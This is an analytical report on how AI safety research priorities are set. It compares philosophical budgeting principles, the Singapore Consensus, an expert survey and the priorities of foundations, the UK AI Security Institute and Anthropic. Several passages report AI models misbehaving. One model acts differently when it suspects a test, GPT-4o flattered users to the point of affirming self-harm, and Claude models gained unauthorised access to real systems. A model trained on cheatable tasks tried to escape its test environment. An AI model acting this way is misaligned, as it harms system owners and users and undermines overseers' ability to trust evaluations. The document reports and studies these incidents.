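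One option is to make an equal effort against each disease. Many societies think that everyone has an equal claim to health, whatever it costs to provide, and which disease a person gets is mostly a matter of luck. The deliberators might therefore ignore tractability and fund research on an easy disease and a hard one equally. The simplest version for AI would give A and B half the budget each, whatever the value of *p*.

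However, an equal split can be manipulated. If somebody listed voice cloning and forged images as separate risks, fraud would get two thirds of the money. Millum avoids the same problem in medicine by assuming that people classify diseases according to real differences in their causes, symptoms or treatment. That assumption is harder to make about AI risks, because one model can produce several kinds of harm.

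The deliberators might instead aim to reduce both risks by the same fraction, which means spending more on the harder problem, or they might favour the more tractable one. Suppose a million dollars of research removes ten times as large a fraction of the loss from fraud (A) as of the loss from the catastrophe (B). If the deliberators weight each expected loss by tractability, A counts for ten times as much as before, and B's share of the budget at the lowest probability falls from 9% to 1%. If they aim for equal reductions, B needs ten times as much money as A and gets 91%. People who agreed about tractability could therefore still use it to justify either budget.

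Larroulet Philippi also suggests that the deliberators might give priority to the worst off. The fair-share principle adds up suffering regardless of how much each person bears. Wang gives an example from 2019, when back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's lost healthy years, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. If the problems were equally tractable, the two groups would get almost the same funding under the principle, although a typical case of malaria is much worse than a typical case of back pain.

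Millum uses a simple model to show that a proportional split can save fewer healthy years in total and also do less for the patients who are worst off. The model has 100 patients and $12 million for research, and each million spent on a disease saves one healthy year for every patient who has it. In one version, 75 patients have a disease that takes 40 healthy years from each of them, and 25 have a disease that takes 20. A proportional split puts $10.3 million into the severe disease, and the patients still lose 2,685 healthy years in total. If the whole $12 million goes to the severe disease, they lose 2,600.

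The model deliberately makes the crude assumption that every extra dollar buys the same progress. Millum later drops this assumption and recommends spreading the money, since nobody knows in advance which research will succeed. But he still thinks funders should give severe diseases more than a proportional share. He does not say how much more, and Wang objects that this leaves funders without clear guidance.

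It is also unclear who is worst off when the choice is between fraud and catastrophe. Suppose the deliberators count each unit of loss three times if it falls on the worst-off people. If the worst off are those who would die in the catastrophe, B's share at the lowest probability rises from 9% to 23%. If they are poor people who lose their savings to fraud, B's share falls to 3%. *Prioritarianism for Global Health* (2015) argues that disadvantages other than ill health should help to determine who is worst off, which would strengthen the case for choosing the fraud victims. It also mentions maximin, an extreme version of prioritarianism that puts helping the worst off before everything else. A funder who followed maximin strictly could end up spending the whole budget on one risk.

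The table gives B's share of the budget under each of these principles.

| Principle | B's share if *p* is 1% | B's share if *p* is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| Equal effort | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Fair share weighted by tractability | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Equal results | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Priority to victims of the catastrophe | 99.7% | 23.1% |
| Priority to poor victims of fraud | 97.1% | 3.2% |

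If the deliberators accept a probability of 1%, B gets more than 90% of the money under every principle except equal effort, so they could leave much of the philosophical disagreement unresolved. At 0.001%, B's share ranges from 1% to 91%, depending on the principle.

All of these calculations assume that a larger or harder problem calls for more research, which Wang doubts. Road injuries account for about 2–3% of the global burden of disease, but safer roads and seat-belt laws would probably prevent more of them than extra medical research would. Stricter checks by banks might likewise do more against voice-cloning fraud than any study of AI models. Wang also points out that almost a quarter of British health research funding goes to work of general relevance, such as basic biology, and the fair-share principle doesn't help decide how large that part of the budget should be. The same difficulty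 arises for interpretability research, which is of general relevance to AI risks.

A funder also has to consider what other funders support. Millum reports that in 2018 the British government spent 13.2% of its disease-specific research money on cancer, which caused 19.7% of the country's lost healthy years. Including charities raises cancer's share to about 26%, so it looks underfunded only when government spending is considered alone. Likewise, a government might reasonably spend only 9% of its AI safety budget on loss of control if companies and foundations were already spending heavily on it.

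### Why nobody can know what the deliberators would choose

Larroulet Philippi uses the rival principles in a larger argument against Kitcher. He distinguishes two kinds of ideal. An "ideal-answer" describes the right outcome. The political philosopher John Rawls, for example, asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their position in society. Once somebody has worked out those principles, a society can apply them without repeating the imagined choice. An "ideal-procedure" describes the right way to decide. If fair elections should settle who governs, for example, a society has to hold an election to find out who should govern.

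Kitcher's ideal for research agendas is an ideal-answer, because he wants institutions to reach the deliberators' conclusions by whatever means work. Some passages in his 2011 book seem to recommend copying the deliberators' procedure, but Larroulet Philippi finds these only where Kitcher discusses simpler decisions, such as rules for experiments on animals. An ideal-answer can guide funders only if they can discover what the answer is, and Larroulet Philippi argues that they cannot do this for research agendas.

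Rawls saw the same difficulty and simplified his thought experiment to deal with it. The people in it know nothing about their own circumstances, care only about their own interests, and all want the same basic goods. They choose from a short list of principles. These simplifications turn the question into a fairly well-defined problem of choice under uncertainty, but philosophers still dispute whether Rawls identified the right principles.

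Kitcher's deliberators have none of these advantages. They represent the whole world and start with different preferences. They have to draw up the whole research agenda themselves, rather than choosing from a short list of options, and decide how much support each project gets. Larroulet Philippi sees no reason to think that anyone could predict the result, and notes that Kitcher himself often finds it hard to predict.

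It might be easier to predict the principles that the deliberators would adopt and then work out the budget from those, as Kitcher does with the fair-share principle. Larroulet Philippi replies that this method works, if at all, only within a field like medicine, where suffering from disease can serve as a common measure. The deliberators could not use it to divide money between health, education and cosmology. Welfare cannot serve as a common measure across these fields, because Kitcher ties it to what people want, and nobody knows what everyone in the world wants.

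A budget for AI risks falls between these cases. All the projects in it aim to prevent harm, which makes them easier to compare than a vaccine and a telescope. But the harms include stolen savings, lost skills, unemployment and death. Reiss and Kitcher concede that even the DALY requires awkward choices. The scale they cite counts a year of deafness as a loss of 0.24 to 0.36 healthy years, and a year of blindness as a loss of 0.50 to 0.70. The "units" in the example above hide many comparisons harder than this one.

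Larroulet Philippi also objects that Kitcher's description of the deliberators doesn't imply that they would adopt the fair-share principle, even for medicine. They could just as easily choose equal effort, equal results or priority to the worst off. Wang adds that deliberators who learned how long the world had neglected malaria might feel enough sympathy to give the disease more than its fair share.

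A funder could try to find out what the ideal deliberators would choose by convening a small panel of real people. Larroulet Philippi thinks this would not work either, because the panel's decision is evidence of that choice only if the panel resembles the ideal deliberators closely enough. Like Gaillard, he doubts that real people could meet Kitcher's conditions of representation, information and mutual engagement, and he thinks mutual engagement is even harder to reproduce than wide knowledge.

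The argument is convincing for exact budgets. In the example, someone who claimed to know what the ideal deliberators would spend on loss of control could defend almost any figure from 1% to 99%. Knowing which principle the deliberators would adopt would not settle the figure, because they would still need a probability, and Kitcher's ideal experts know no more than real ones. But Larroulet Philippi requires the ideal to yield a complete research agenda, which is a lot to ask, and a funder might manage with less.

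### Using the ideal without knowing the answer

A defender of Kitcher could admit that nobody knows the best agenda and still use the ideal to reject bad ones. Keren rejects the ideal himself, but he gives a good reason to think this is possible. He argues that neglecting poor people's diseases would be unjustifiable on any plausible view of equality, whether it is concerned with total welfare, the position of the worst off, or giving everyone equal consideration or an equal say. If every reasonable principle condemns an agenda, nobody has to predict which principle the deliberators would adopt.

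This works well for malaria, because the facts are fairly clear and the shortfall is so large, but less well for AI. If everybody accepted a 1% probability for the catastrophe, giving it only a tenth of the budget would be too little under every principle in the table. At 0.001%, the principles have in common only that B should get at least 1% and at most 91%. While the probability is disputed, they rule out little except ignoring one of the risks almost completely. That is still useful, since a funder could easily neglect fraud because it seems mundane, or loss of control because it seems far-fetched.

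But this defence gives up most of what Kitcher wanted. A funder could not use the ideal to choose among the many agendas that remain. The imagined conversation would also become unnecessary, because a funder could see where the principles agree by comparing them directly.

Another option is to treat the ideal as a procedure to imitate. Hilligardt and Wilholt, in *Science and Democracy*, read Kitcher's conversation mainly as a theoretical device for explaining what it means for a research agenda to be correct. But they note that he also recommends approaching the ideal through his groups of specially taught citizens, who would go "behind the scenes" of research. Other philosophers suggest random samples of the population, consultation with interested groups, or social research on what the public values. Organisers who imitate the procedure no longer have to predict what ideal deliberators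 would decide. They try to make a real panel as representative, well informed and considerate as they can, and the panel's decision has authority because of how its members reached it.

The drawback is that nobody can then compare the decision with a correct answer. If one well-run panel gave the catastrophe 9% of the budget and another gave it 99%, the two decisions would be equally legitimate. Critics could complain that a panel left out an important group or received a biased briefing, but they could not say that it had chosen the wrong budget. People accept something similar in elections, where a result can be legitimate even if the voters made a mistake. But a funder who accepted it here would give up Kitcher's standard for judging institutions.

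Imitating an ideal can also mislead organisers about the participants. Hilligardt and Wilholt discuss the philosopher Charles Mills's complaint that Rawls's picture of perfectly rational deliberators leaves out facts that matter for understanding real societies. Organisers who modelled a panel on a conversation among equals might forget that a retired professor and a night cleaner probably won't speak with equal confidence or find it equally easy to attend.

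Wang ultimately advises against using the fair-share principle as a first draft that panel members could adjust for severity, cost and tractability. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she worries that people stop thinking once they have a simple number, because it feels so clear. The danger would be considerable if panel members read in a briefing that loss of control deserved 99.0% of the budget, since the decimal point would make a guess about probability look like a measurement.

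Organisers could reduce this danger by asking the panel for several budgets, one for each probability that a serious group of experts defends. The members would still have to decide how much priority to give the worst off, whether to favour tractable problems, and how much weight to give people not yet born, but they would not have to decide which experts were right.

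## Priorities set by experts: the Singapore Consensus

Specialists have tried to set priorities for AI safety research by agreeing on a common text. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a one-day meeting in April 2025 that drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. A second edition followed in July 2026. The winter before that meeting, a think tank asked specialists to score individual lines of research. Their scores produced a ranking, which the Consensus does not contain.

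### A list without an order

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, convened the 2025 meeting with support from the country's digital ministry. According to Singapore Conference on AI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*, the organisers planned for 50 participants, about half the number who came. They published the participants' names and affiliations, but their account of the process omits how they chose them. Participants came from universities, government institutes and non-profit organisations, and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) said that Singapore was also hosting a large machine-learning conference with some 8,500 participants. The timing was therefore most convenient for machine-learning researchers, who were already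 in town.

A planning committee of eight senior researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, wrote the first draft. They drew on the 2025 edition of Bengio's international assessment and on earlier lists of priorities, some of them from AI companies. Everyone at the meeting could comment in writing or in person. The organisers revised the text several times, aiming to keep the points most people agreed on.

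The result divides technical safety research into three areas.

- Risk assessment covers ways of measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, field studies of AI's effects on people, and secure arrangements for outside auditors.
- Development covers ways of building a system that does what people want. Researchers specify the behaviour they want, design a system to produce it, and verify that the system does so.
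- Control covers what people can do after a system is running, such as monitoring it, switching it off, or using weaker systems to supervise a stronger one.

This scheme sorts research mainly by method, so it deals more with how to study AI risks than with which ones to study. Loss of control has its own subsection. Biological weapons appear among several dangerous capabilities that researchers should test for, and effects on labour appear in a list of nine topics for field studies. The Consensus does not rank the three areas or suggest how much money each should get, so a funder could not use it to decide whether fraud deserves more money than biological weapons. This probably made agreement easier, because nobody had to accept that their own subject mattered less than someone else's.

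The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and excludes research on AI policy. It gives no reason for this, although it stresses that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. The exclusion affects some risks more than others. Technical researchers can help make a model refuse a request for a toxin, but if AI puts people out of work, the useful questions may be about tax, job training or competition law. The Singapore Consensus calls for field studies to measure AI's effects on labour, inequality and market concentration, but leaves out research on what governments might do about them.

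*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, followed a two-day meeting with participants from 13 countries. The contributors added a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents had become more frequent. This area covers preparing for failures and misuse that are not prevented.

The new edition also comes closer to an agenda organised by risk. It lists the most urgent research in each of seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control. Job losses are not among them, since the area on the economy is about making agents reliable and secure enough for businesses to use. The contributors do not rank the seven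 areas. They report a high level of agreement on priorities but admit that they do not all agree on how to prioritise the research. Presumably most of them think that every item matters but disagree about which items matter more, and a funder with a limited budget needs to know which do.

### A ranking from 53 specialists

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank research directions in *Expert Survey*, working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They point out that earlier overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, do not explicitly do this. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, starting with researchers who were first authors on papers that exemplified each area. Only 53 took part, about one in ten.

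Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about and rated areas within them by how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact). The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two statements' average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

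They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for both statements. The table shows some of the results, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
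| 3 | Testing models for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 75 | Theory of which solutions training methods favour | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | Theory of how training searches for good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The ranking is fragile, since one more respondent could have moved the top area, forecasting new abilities, from first place to joint eighth. Three people rated its importance, and all of them strongly agreed that it was important, so the average was 5. Four people rated its tractability, with an average of 4.25, which gave a promise score of 21.25 (5 × 4.25). If a fourth person had disagreed that the area was important and given it a 2, the average for importance would have dropped to 4.25 and the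 promise score to 18.06. O'Brien and colleagues advise reading the results as directional. The result for monitoring agents is more robust because each statement received nine ratings, with little disagreement.

A deeper problem with using these scores to divide a budget is that the importance scale measures how strongly people agree with a statement, not the size of the harm. Two respondents might both strongly agree even if one thinks that solving a problem would avert a thousand deaths and the other thinks it would avert human extinction. No area can score more than five times as high on importance as any other. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of catastrophe meant an expected loss 100 times as large as the loss from fraud. The survey could rank those two risks, but it could not show a gap of that size.

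The 29 unranked areas include all six areas of research on fairness, all four on accountability, all five on ethics and all five on privacy. Too few people rated these areas for O'Brien and colleagues to score them. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the sample contained so many machine-learning academics. Among the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise, and 7% gave public policy. A funder who followed the ranking would overlook algorithmic bias, even though nobody had decided it was unimportant.

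### What specialists can judge

Lay people could easily see why access to a powerful model matters, and might put a lot of money into controlling that access. The survey's respondents also thought it mattered, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for security problems of this kind. A panel would probably need a specialist's help to reach that conclusion.

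Specialists can also recognise when a problem doesn't mainly need research. The 2026 meeting's contributors consider the science of preventing child sexual abuse material and "nudification" (making fake naked images of real people) comparatively mature. They think the main obstacles are that companies have not agreed on standards or adopted existing tools, and that users can remove safeguards from some models. A panel that looked only at the size of the harm might fund more studies when stricter enforcement would do more good.

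These judgements are still forecasts, and specialists can differ widely about them. Eleven or twelve people rated each of the survey's areas on mathematical verification of AI safety. Their ratings of tractability, meaning whether researchers could make progress, had a variance of 2.97 for building systems that lend themselves to such verification. An even split between the lowest and highest possible ratings would have produced a variance of about 4.4. The average tractability rating of 3.33 therefore mostly reflects disagreement rather than shared mild optimism. O'Brien and colleagues publish figures for the areas with the most disagreement, and these figures are as useful to a funder as the ranking.

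Another argument for relying on specialists is that they can spot a risk before it does much harm. The Singapore Consensus noted in 2025 that AI systems can behave differently when they infer that they are in a simulation. A year later, this had become a practical obstacle to testing. The 2026 edition describes an evaluation of a Claude model by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The model's output referred to the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A citizens' assembly would be unlikely to raise this problem unprompted.

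The 2026 Singapore Consensus claims that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives were too weak to prevent them. This is plausible but hard to check, because the paper does not name the incidents.

Specialists did less well with emotional dependence on chatbots. In 2025 mental health was only one of nine topics for field studies. In the same month as the meeting, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that its GPT-4o model had become excessively flattering, to the point of affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. By 2026 there had been suicides involving chatbots, and mental health was part of one of the seven policy areas. The 2026 edition cites an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly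 six months before journalists reported on it. Researchers had to analyse the posts, but the users had noticed the problem from their own experience. An agenda-setting process that consults only specialists can easily miss such early warnings.

Specialists can also be quick. Singapore's AI safety institute released the Consensus 12 days after the meeting, although the planning committee had started drafting earlier (Singapore AISI, 2025). The citizens' assemblies in the OECD's data took far longer. But O'Brien and colleagues, who began consulting specialists about their survey in October 2024, did not publish the results until May 2025. By then, they note, new kinds of reasoning model had raised problems that the survey did not capture.

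### When the people who choose also do the work

Experts who set research priorities may favour their own field, as may experts who brief a citizens' panel. O'Brien and colleagues invited people who had published in the listed areas and asked them to rate only areas in which they had expertise. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but one would also expect this result if researchers tend to think well of their own subject. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how far respondents favoured their own work.

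Kitcher's rule against experts with a personal stake would exclude most of the people who understand AI safety research, and certainly AI companies. Their staff helped shape the Singapore Consensus, and its planning committee used earlier priority lists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company has a reason to prefer research that makes its products more reliable over research that might show it should not release them.

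The results of both exercises suggest that participants were not guided only by self-interest. The Consensus calls for outside auditors to have secure access to companies' models, which companies would not obviously request. In the survey, ten people rated training AI systems on feedback from other AI systems at an average of 3.1 for importance and 2.8 for tractability. People who only wanted to attract money to their field would be unlikely to give such middling scores. However, respondents had selected a broad category rather than this particular technique, so some may have been giving low scores to other researchers' work.

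O'Brien and colleagues also hoped that asking people to stay within their expertise would make any bias more uniform. If everyone exaggerates equally, the ranking of areas doesn't change. But with three or four ratings per area, a couple of enthusiasts can lift one area well above another whose researchers are more modest. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a better approach for future surveys, which is to ask respondents for their areas of expertise and account for these in the analysis. A funder could then see whether only the people who work in an area rate it highly.

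This would not address the interests that respondents share. Technical researchers may compete with one another for money, but they all benefit if the total budget for technical research increases. Both exercises left out policy research and called for more investment in technical research. The 2026 Consensus also says that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck to managing AI risks. Readers have more reason to trust that judgement than the call for more investment, because it goes against the contributors' own interests.

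### Deciding which harms are severe

O'Brien and colleagues set the survey's threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or $10 billion. They wanted a concrete threshold that experts from different backgrounds could apply, and they compare it to the numerical safety goals that regulators use for nuclear reactors. But the threshold also determines which harms count, which is a value judgement, and in Kitcher's view nobody is an expert on value judgements.

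The 2026 Consensus cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported having their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. A respondent applying the survey's definition strictly would have to rate research on this abuse as unimportant, unless the abuse also led to many deaths or enormous economic losses. The people who met in Singapore made child safety one of their seven policy areas. This difference has little to do with technical knowledge, and no experiment could settle it.

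Any ranking needs some definition of harm, and it is better to publish one than to leave it vague. This gives the survey an advantage over the Consensus, whose contributors never had to say how they weigh one harm against another. But publishing a value judgement allows other people to object to it without giving them any part in making it. Letting specialists settle value questions as well as technical ones comes close to what Kitcher calls elitism.

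A better defence is that much technical work is useful whatever one's values. Improving the methods for testing AI systems ranked 14th in the survey, with about 15 ratings and unusually little disagreement. Someone worried about fraud and someone worried about biological weapons could both support it. Specialists might reasonably choose this part of the agenda by themselves. Their expertise helps less in deciding whether to spend the next million dollars on tests for weapons risks or on work against abusive deepfakes.

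The argument over who should set the terms of AI safety predates both exercises. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* when the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and was planning its first AI safety summit. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not address critical questions about AI, even as people were setting the field's research priorities. They also noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises their proposal as a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the risks of an AI system as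 part of the wider social systems around it.

Researchers have since done some of what Lazar and Nelson asked for. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a Stanford meeting of AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, which Stanford HAI describes in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). A later *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the two groups but finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want. The 2026 Consensus also partly meets Lazar and Nelson's request by adding an area on societal resilience. However, O'Brien and colleagues left sociotechnical research out of their survey to keep its scope manageable.

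But adding sociologists and ethicists to a meeting of computer scientists still leaves the choice with specialists. In its account of the Stanford workshop, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society calls community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much work on AI safety. It suggests they may have significant knowledge to contribute but leaves open what role they should play.

The organisers of the Singapore meetings have not involved the general public either. The 2026 contributors include staff of the United Nations Development Programme and several civil-society organisations, but the organisers do not describe any panel of lay people. The contributors acknowledge that much of the world has no part in the discussion, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. Many of those people could still lose money or work because of it.

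O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys could add public surveys or participatory workshops to align research priorities with society's values. Their importance score would have to change first, because it combines two judgements. Specialists are better placed to judge how much research would reduce a risk, while a public panel could judge how bad the harm would be and whether 100 deaths is the right threshold. A funder could then combine the panel's answers with the specialists' estimates of risk reduction and tractability.

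## Priorities set by funders and AI companies

The funders of AI safety research are mostly foundations, governments and the companies that build AI systems. They cannot avoid ranking AI risks, because every grant leaves less money for other work. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus did not have to rank the risks because they had no money to divide.

### A foundation's 21 research areas

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives more to AI safety than any other foundation. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research, and more if enough good applications arrived.

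The request listed 21 research areas. In some, one team tries to make a model follow its safety rules reliably while another looks for situations in which it breaks them. Others concern models that might deceive their developers, for example by behaving well during training so they can pursue a different goal later. Seven concern ways to understand or monitor how a model reasons. The foundation marked eight areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three.

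Staff drew up the list in consultation with technical advisers, and admitted that it was biased towards areas the grant evaluators already knew. They said it was not meant to identify the most important research. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a placement for trainee safety researchers at the foundation, anyone writing a section of a future request usually reviews the literature at length and asks many outsiders, presumably specialists, for their views.

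The foundation had chosen a risk before it chose any of the 21 areas. The request is mainly about AI systems, about as capable as people or far more so, that pursue goals nobody gave them. The foundation had separate calls for work on AI governance and on measuring what models can do, but a researcher with a good technical idea about voice-cloning fraud would have found no obvious place for it among the 21 areas. One of the three areas with a high bar was conceptual research on the risks themselves and on which approaches to them look most promising. The foundation described such work as extremely challenging, which may explain the high bar, but the bar still discouraged the research most likely to challenge the foundation's own priorities.

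Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which the foundation expected to answer within two weeks. If staff were interested, they asked for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call were usually enough. Larger grants needed more discussion, and the foundation aimed to decide within about two months. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million.

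Staff could invite an applicant to revise and resubmit, but the published procedure includes no way to appeal a refusal and no chance for the public to comment on the list or the awards. Someone who thought the money should go to a different risk could publish a criticism or look for another funder.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide for people seeking or giving money, reports that the foundation usually finds projects through its own research rather than through applications. The foundation also decides much faster than it used to. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than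 in all of 2025.

A typical grant from the foundation now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the foundation agreed to give $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This speed is impressive, but fewer approvals also mean fewer people inside the foundation have a chance to object.

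### A government fund with company money in it

AI companies contribute to an alignment research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that the public might be expected to influence more easily than a private funder. AISI launched the fund, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million after new backers joined, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the money. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several foundations, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

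*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the work into 11 areas, from information theory and cryptography to AI control (ways of stopping a system from doing harm even if it tries to). Most of the areas are academic disciplines or methods, so an economist or a cognitive scientist can easily find questions that suit them. In every area, the aim is either to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security or to design systems that would not attempt them. Like the foundation, AISI chose which risk to address before it invited anyone to apply.

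*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. It also warns that the most detailed parts of the agenda are not necessarily the most important, because the detail mostly reflects what the institute's own teams and collaborators have worked on. Both funders were open about how their own experience had shaped their lists, but this does not tell a taxpayer what other people would have listed.

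UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes how proposals are selected for funding. Applicants describe a problem and their solution in up to 500 words, and add a timeline and a budget. AISI judges whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving the proposal with an assigned "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors assesses the revised version. Before the final decision, each funder may also score applications "according to their own criteria".

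The guidance does not include those criteria, so a company that contributes money can favour some proposals for reasons that applicants never learn. There is no evidence that any company has used this power to keep out research it would find awkward, and AISI gains money and computing power from the arrangement. But the arrangement lets AI companies influence a government fund in a way that ordinary citizens cannot.

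AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the successful projects came from eight countries. This may only reflect where the strongest teams work, but it means few countries took part even in carrying out the research.

The government names seven members of the project's advisory board, all researchers or heads of research organisations. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant. This overlap is another example of how hard it would be to apply Kitcher's rule against experts with a personal stake. It is not evidence of favouritism, because the application guidance gives the board no role in choosing grants.

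British citizens who dislike the fund's priorities have one advantage over critics of a foundation, because ministers answer to Parliament for public spending. UK AISI also acknowledges that government priorities have helped shape its wider research programme. But voters judge a government on its whole record, and a £27 million research fund will rarely decide how they vote. People in other countries lack even this influence, though the fund is meant to protect them too.

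Government support can also stop abruptly. In February 2026 the UK government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund, would open that summer. The fund's website now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### A company that moves its own staff

An AI company can change its research agenda by reassigning its staff, without inviting proposals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this twice in 2026.

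According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the first change began in early April, when the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training new models to safeguards and security. It had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

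Anthropic did all this before it discovered that its models were breaking into other people's computers. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Another organisation ran the test environment and had left it connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later, AISI reported an incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's work in the spring was early and large in scale, but the company admits that it missed evaluations, especially those by third parties, and the failures occurred there.

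The incidents changed Anthropic's priorities again within about a month. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier simulated tasks on which its models train. It built software that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to isolate their test environments, check them before each evaluation and monitor the models throughout. By the end of August, both kinds of cybersecurity test and most of the training had resumed.

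Anthropic's researchers suspected that faulty training tasks, which reward a model for cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To investigate, they trained a model on 80 such tasks and then tested it in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The model tried to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not behave as badly. This supports the researchers' suspicion but does not prove that faulty tasks caused the incidents, and Anthropic does not think they were the only cause. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that it had added pre-release tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

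Anthropic could move quickly from a problem to a staffed project because the people who chose the response also controlled the staff. It does not mention consulting anyone outside the company before making the changes. Outsiders influenced its priorities mainly through what they disclosed. Anthropic began looking for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one.

Anthropic gives outsiders some other ways to influence it. It promises in its *Voluntary commitments* to use feedback from outside specialists when it identifies risks. It also publishes some of its most important safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, so that people can compare them with what it does. After the July incidents, it planned for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to carry out an independent review. Anthropic still makes the choices, though these measures make them easier to criticise.

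Some of the criticism came from the US Congress. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the company began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Members of Congress can press a company to explain itself, but they usually do so only after something has gone wrong.

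### How concentrated the money is

One funder's blind spots would matter less if there were many other funders of similar size. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the best recent estimate of who funds AI safety research. The table shows its figures, with the smaller funders combined and the percentages calculated from the totals.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
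| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1,000 million | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Others | $29 million | 5% | $50 million | 3% |

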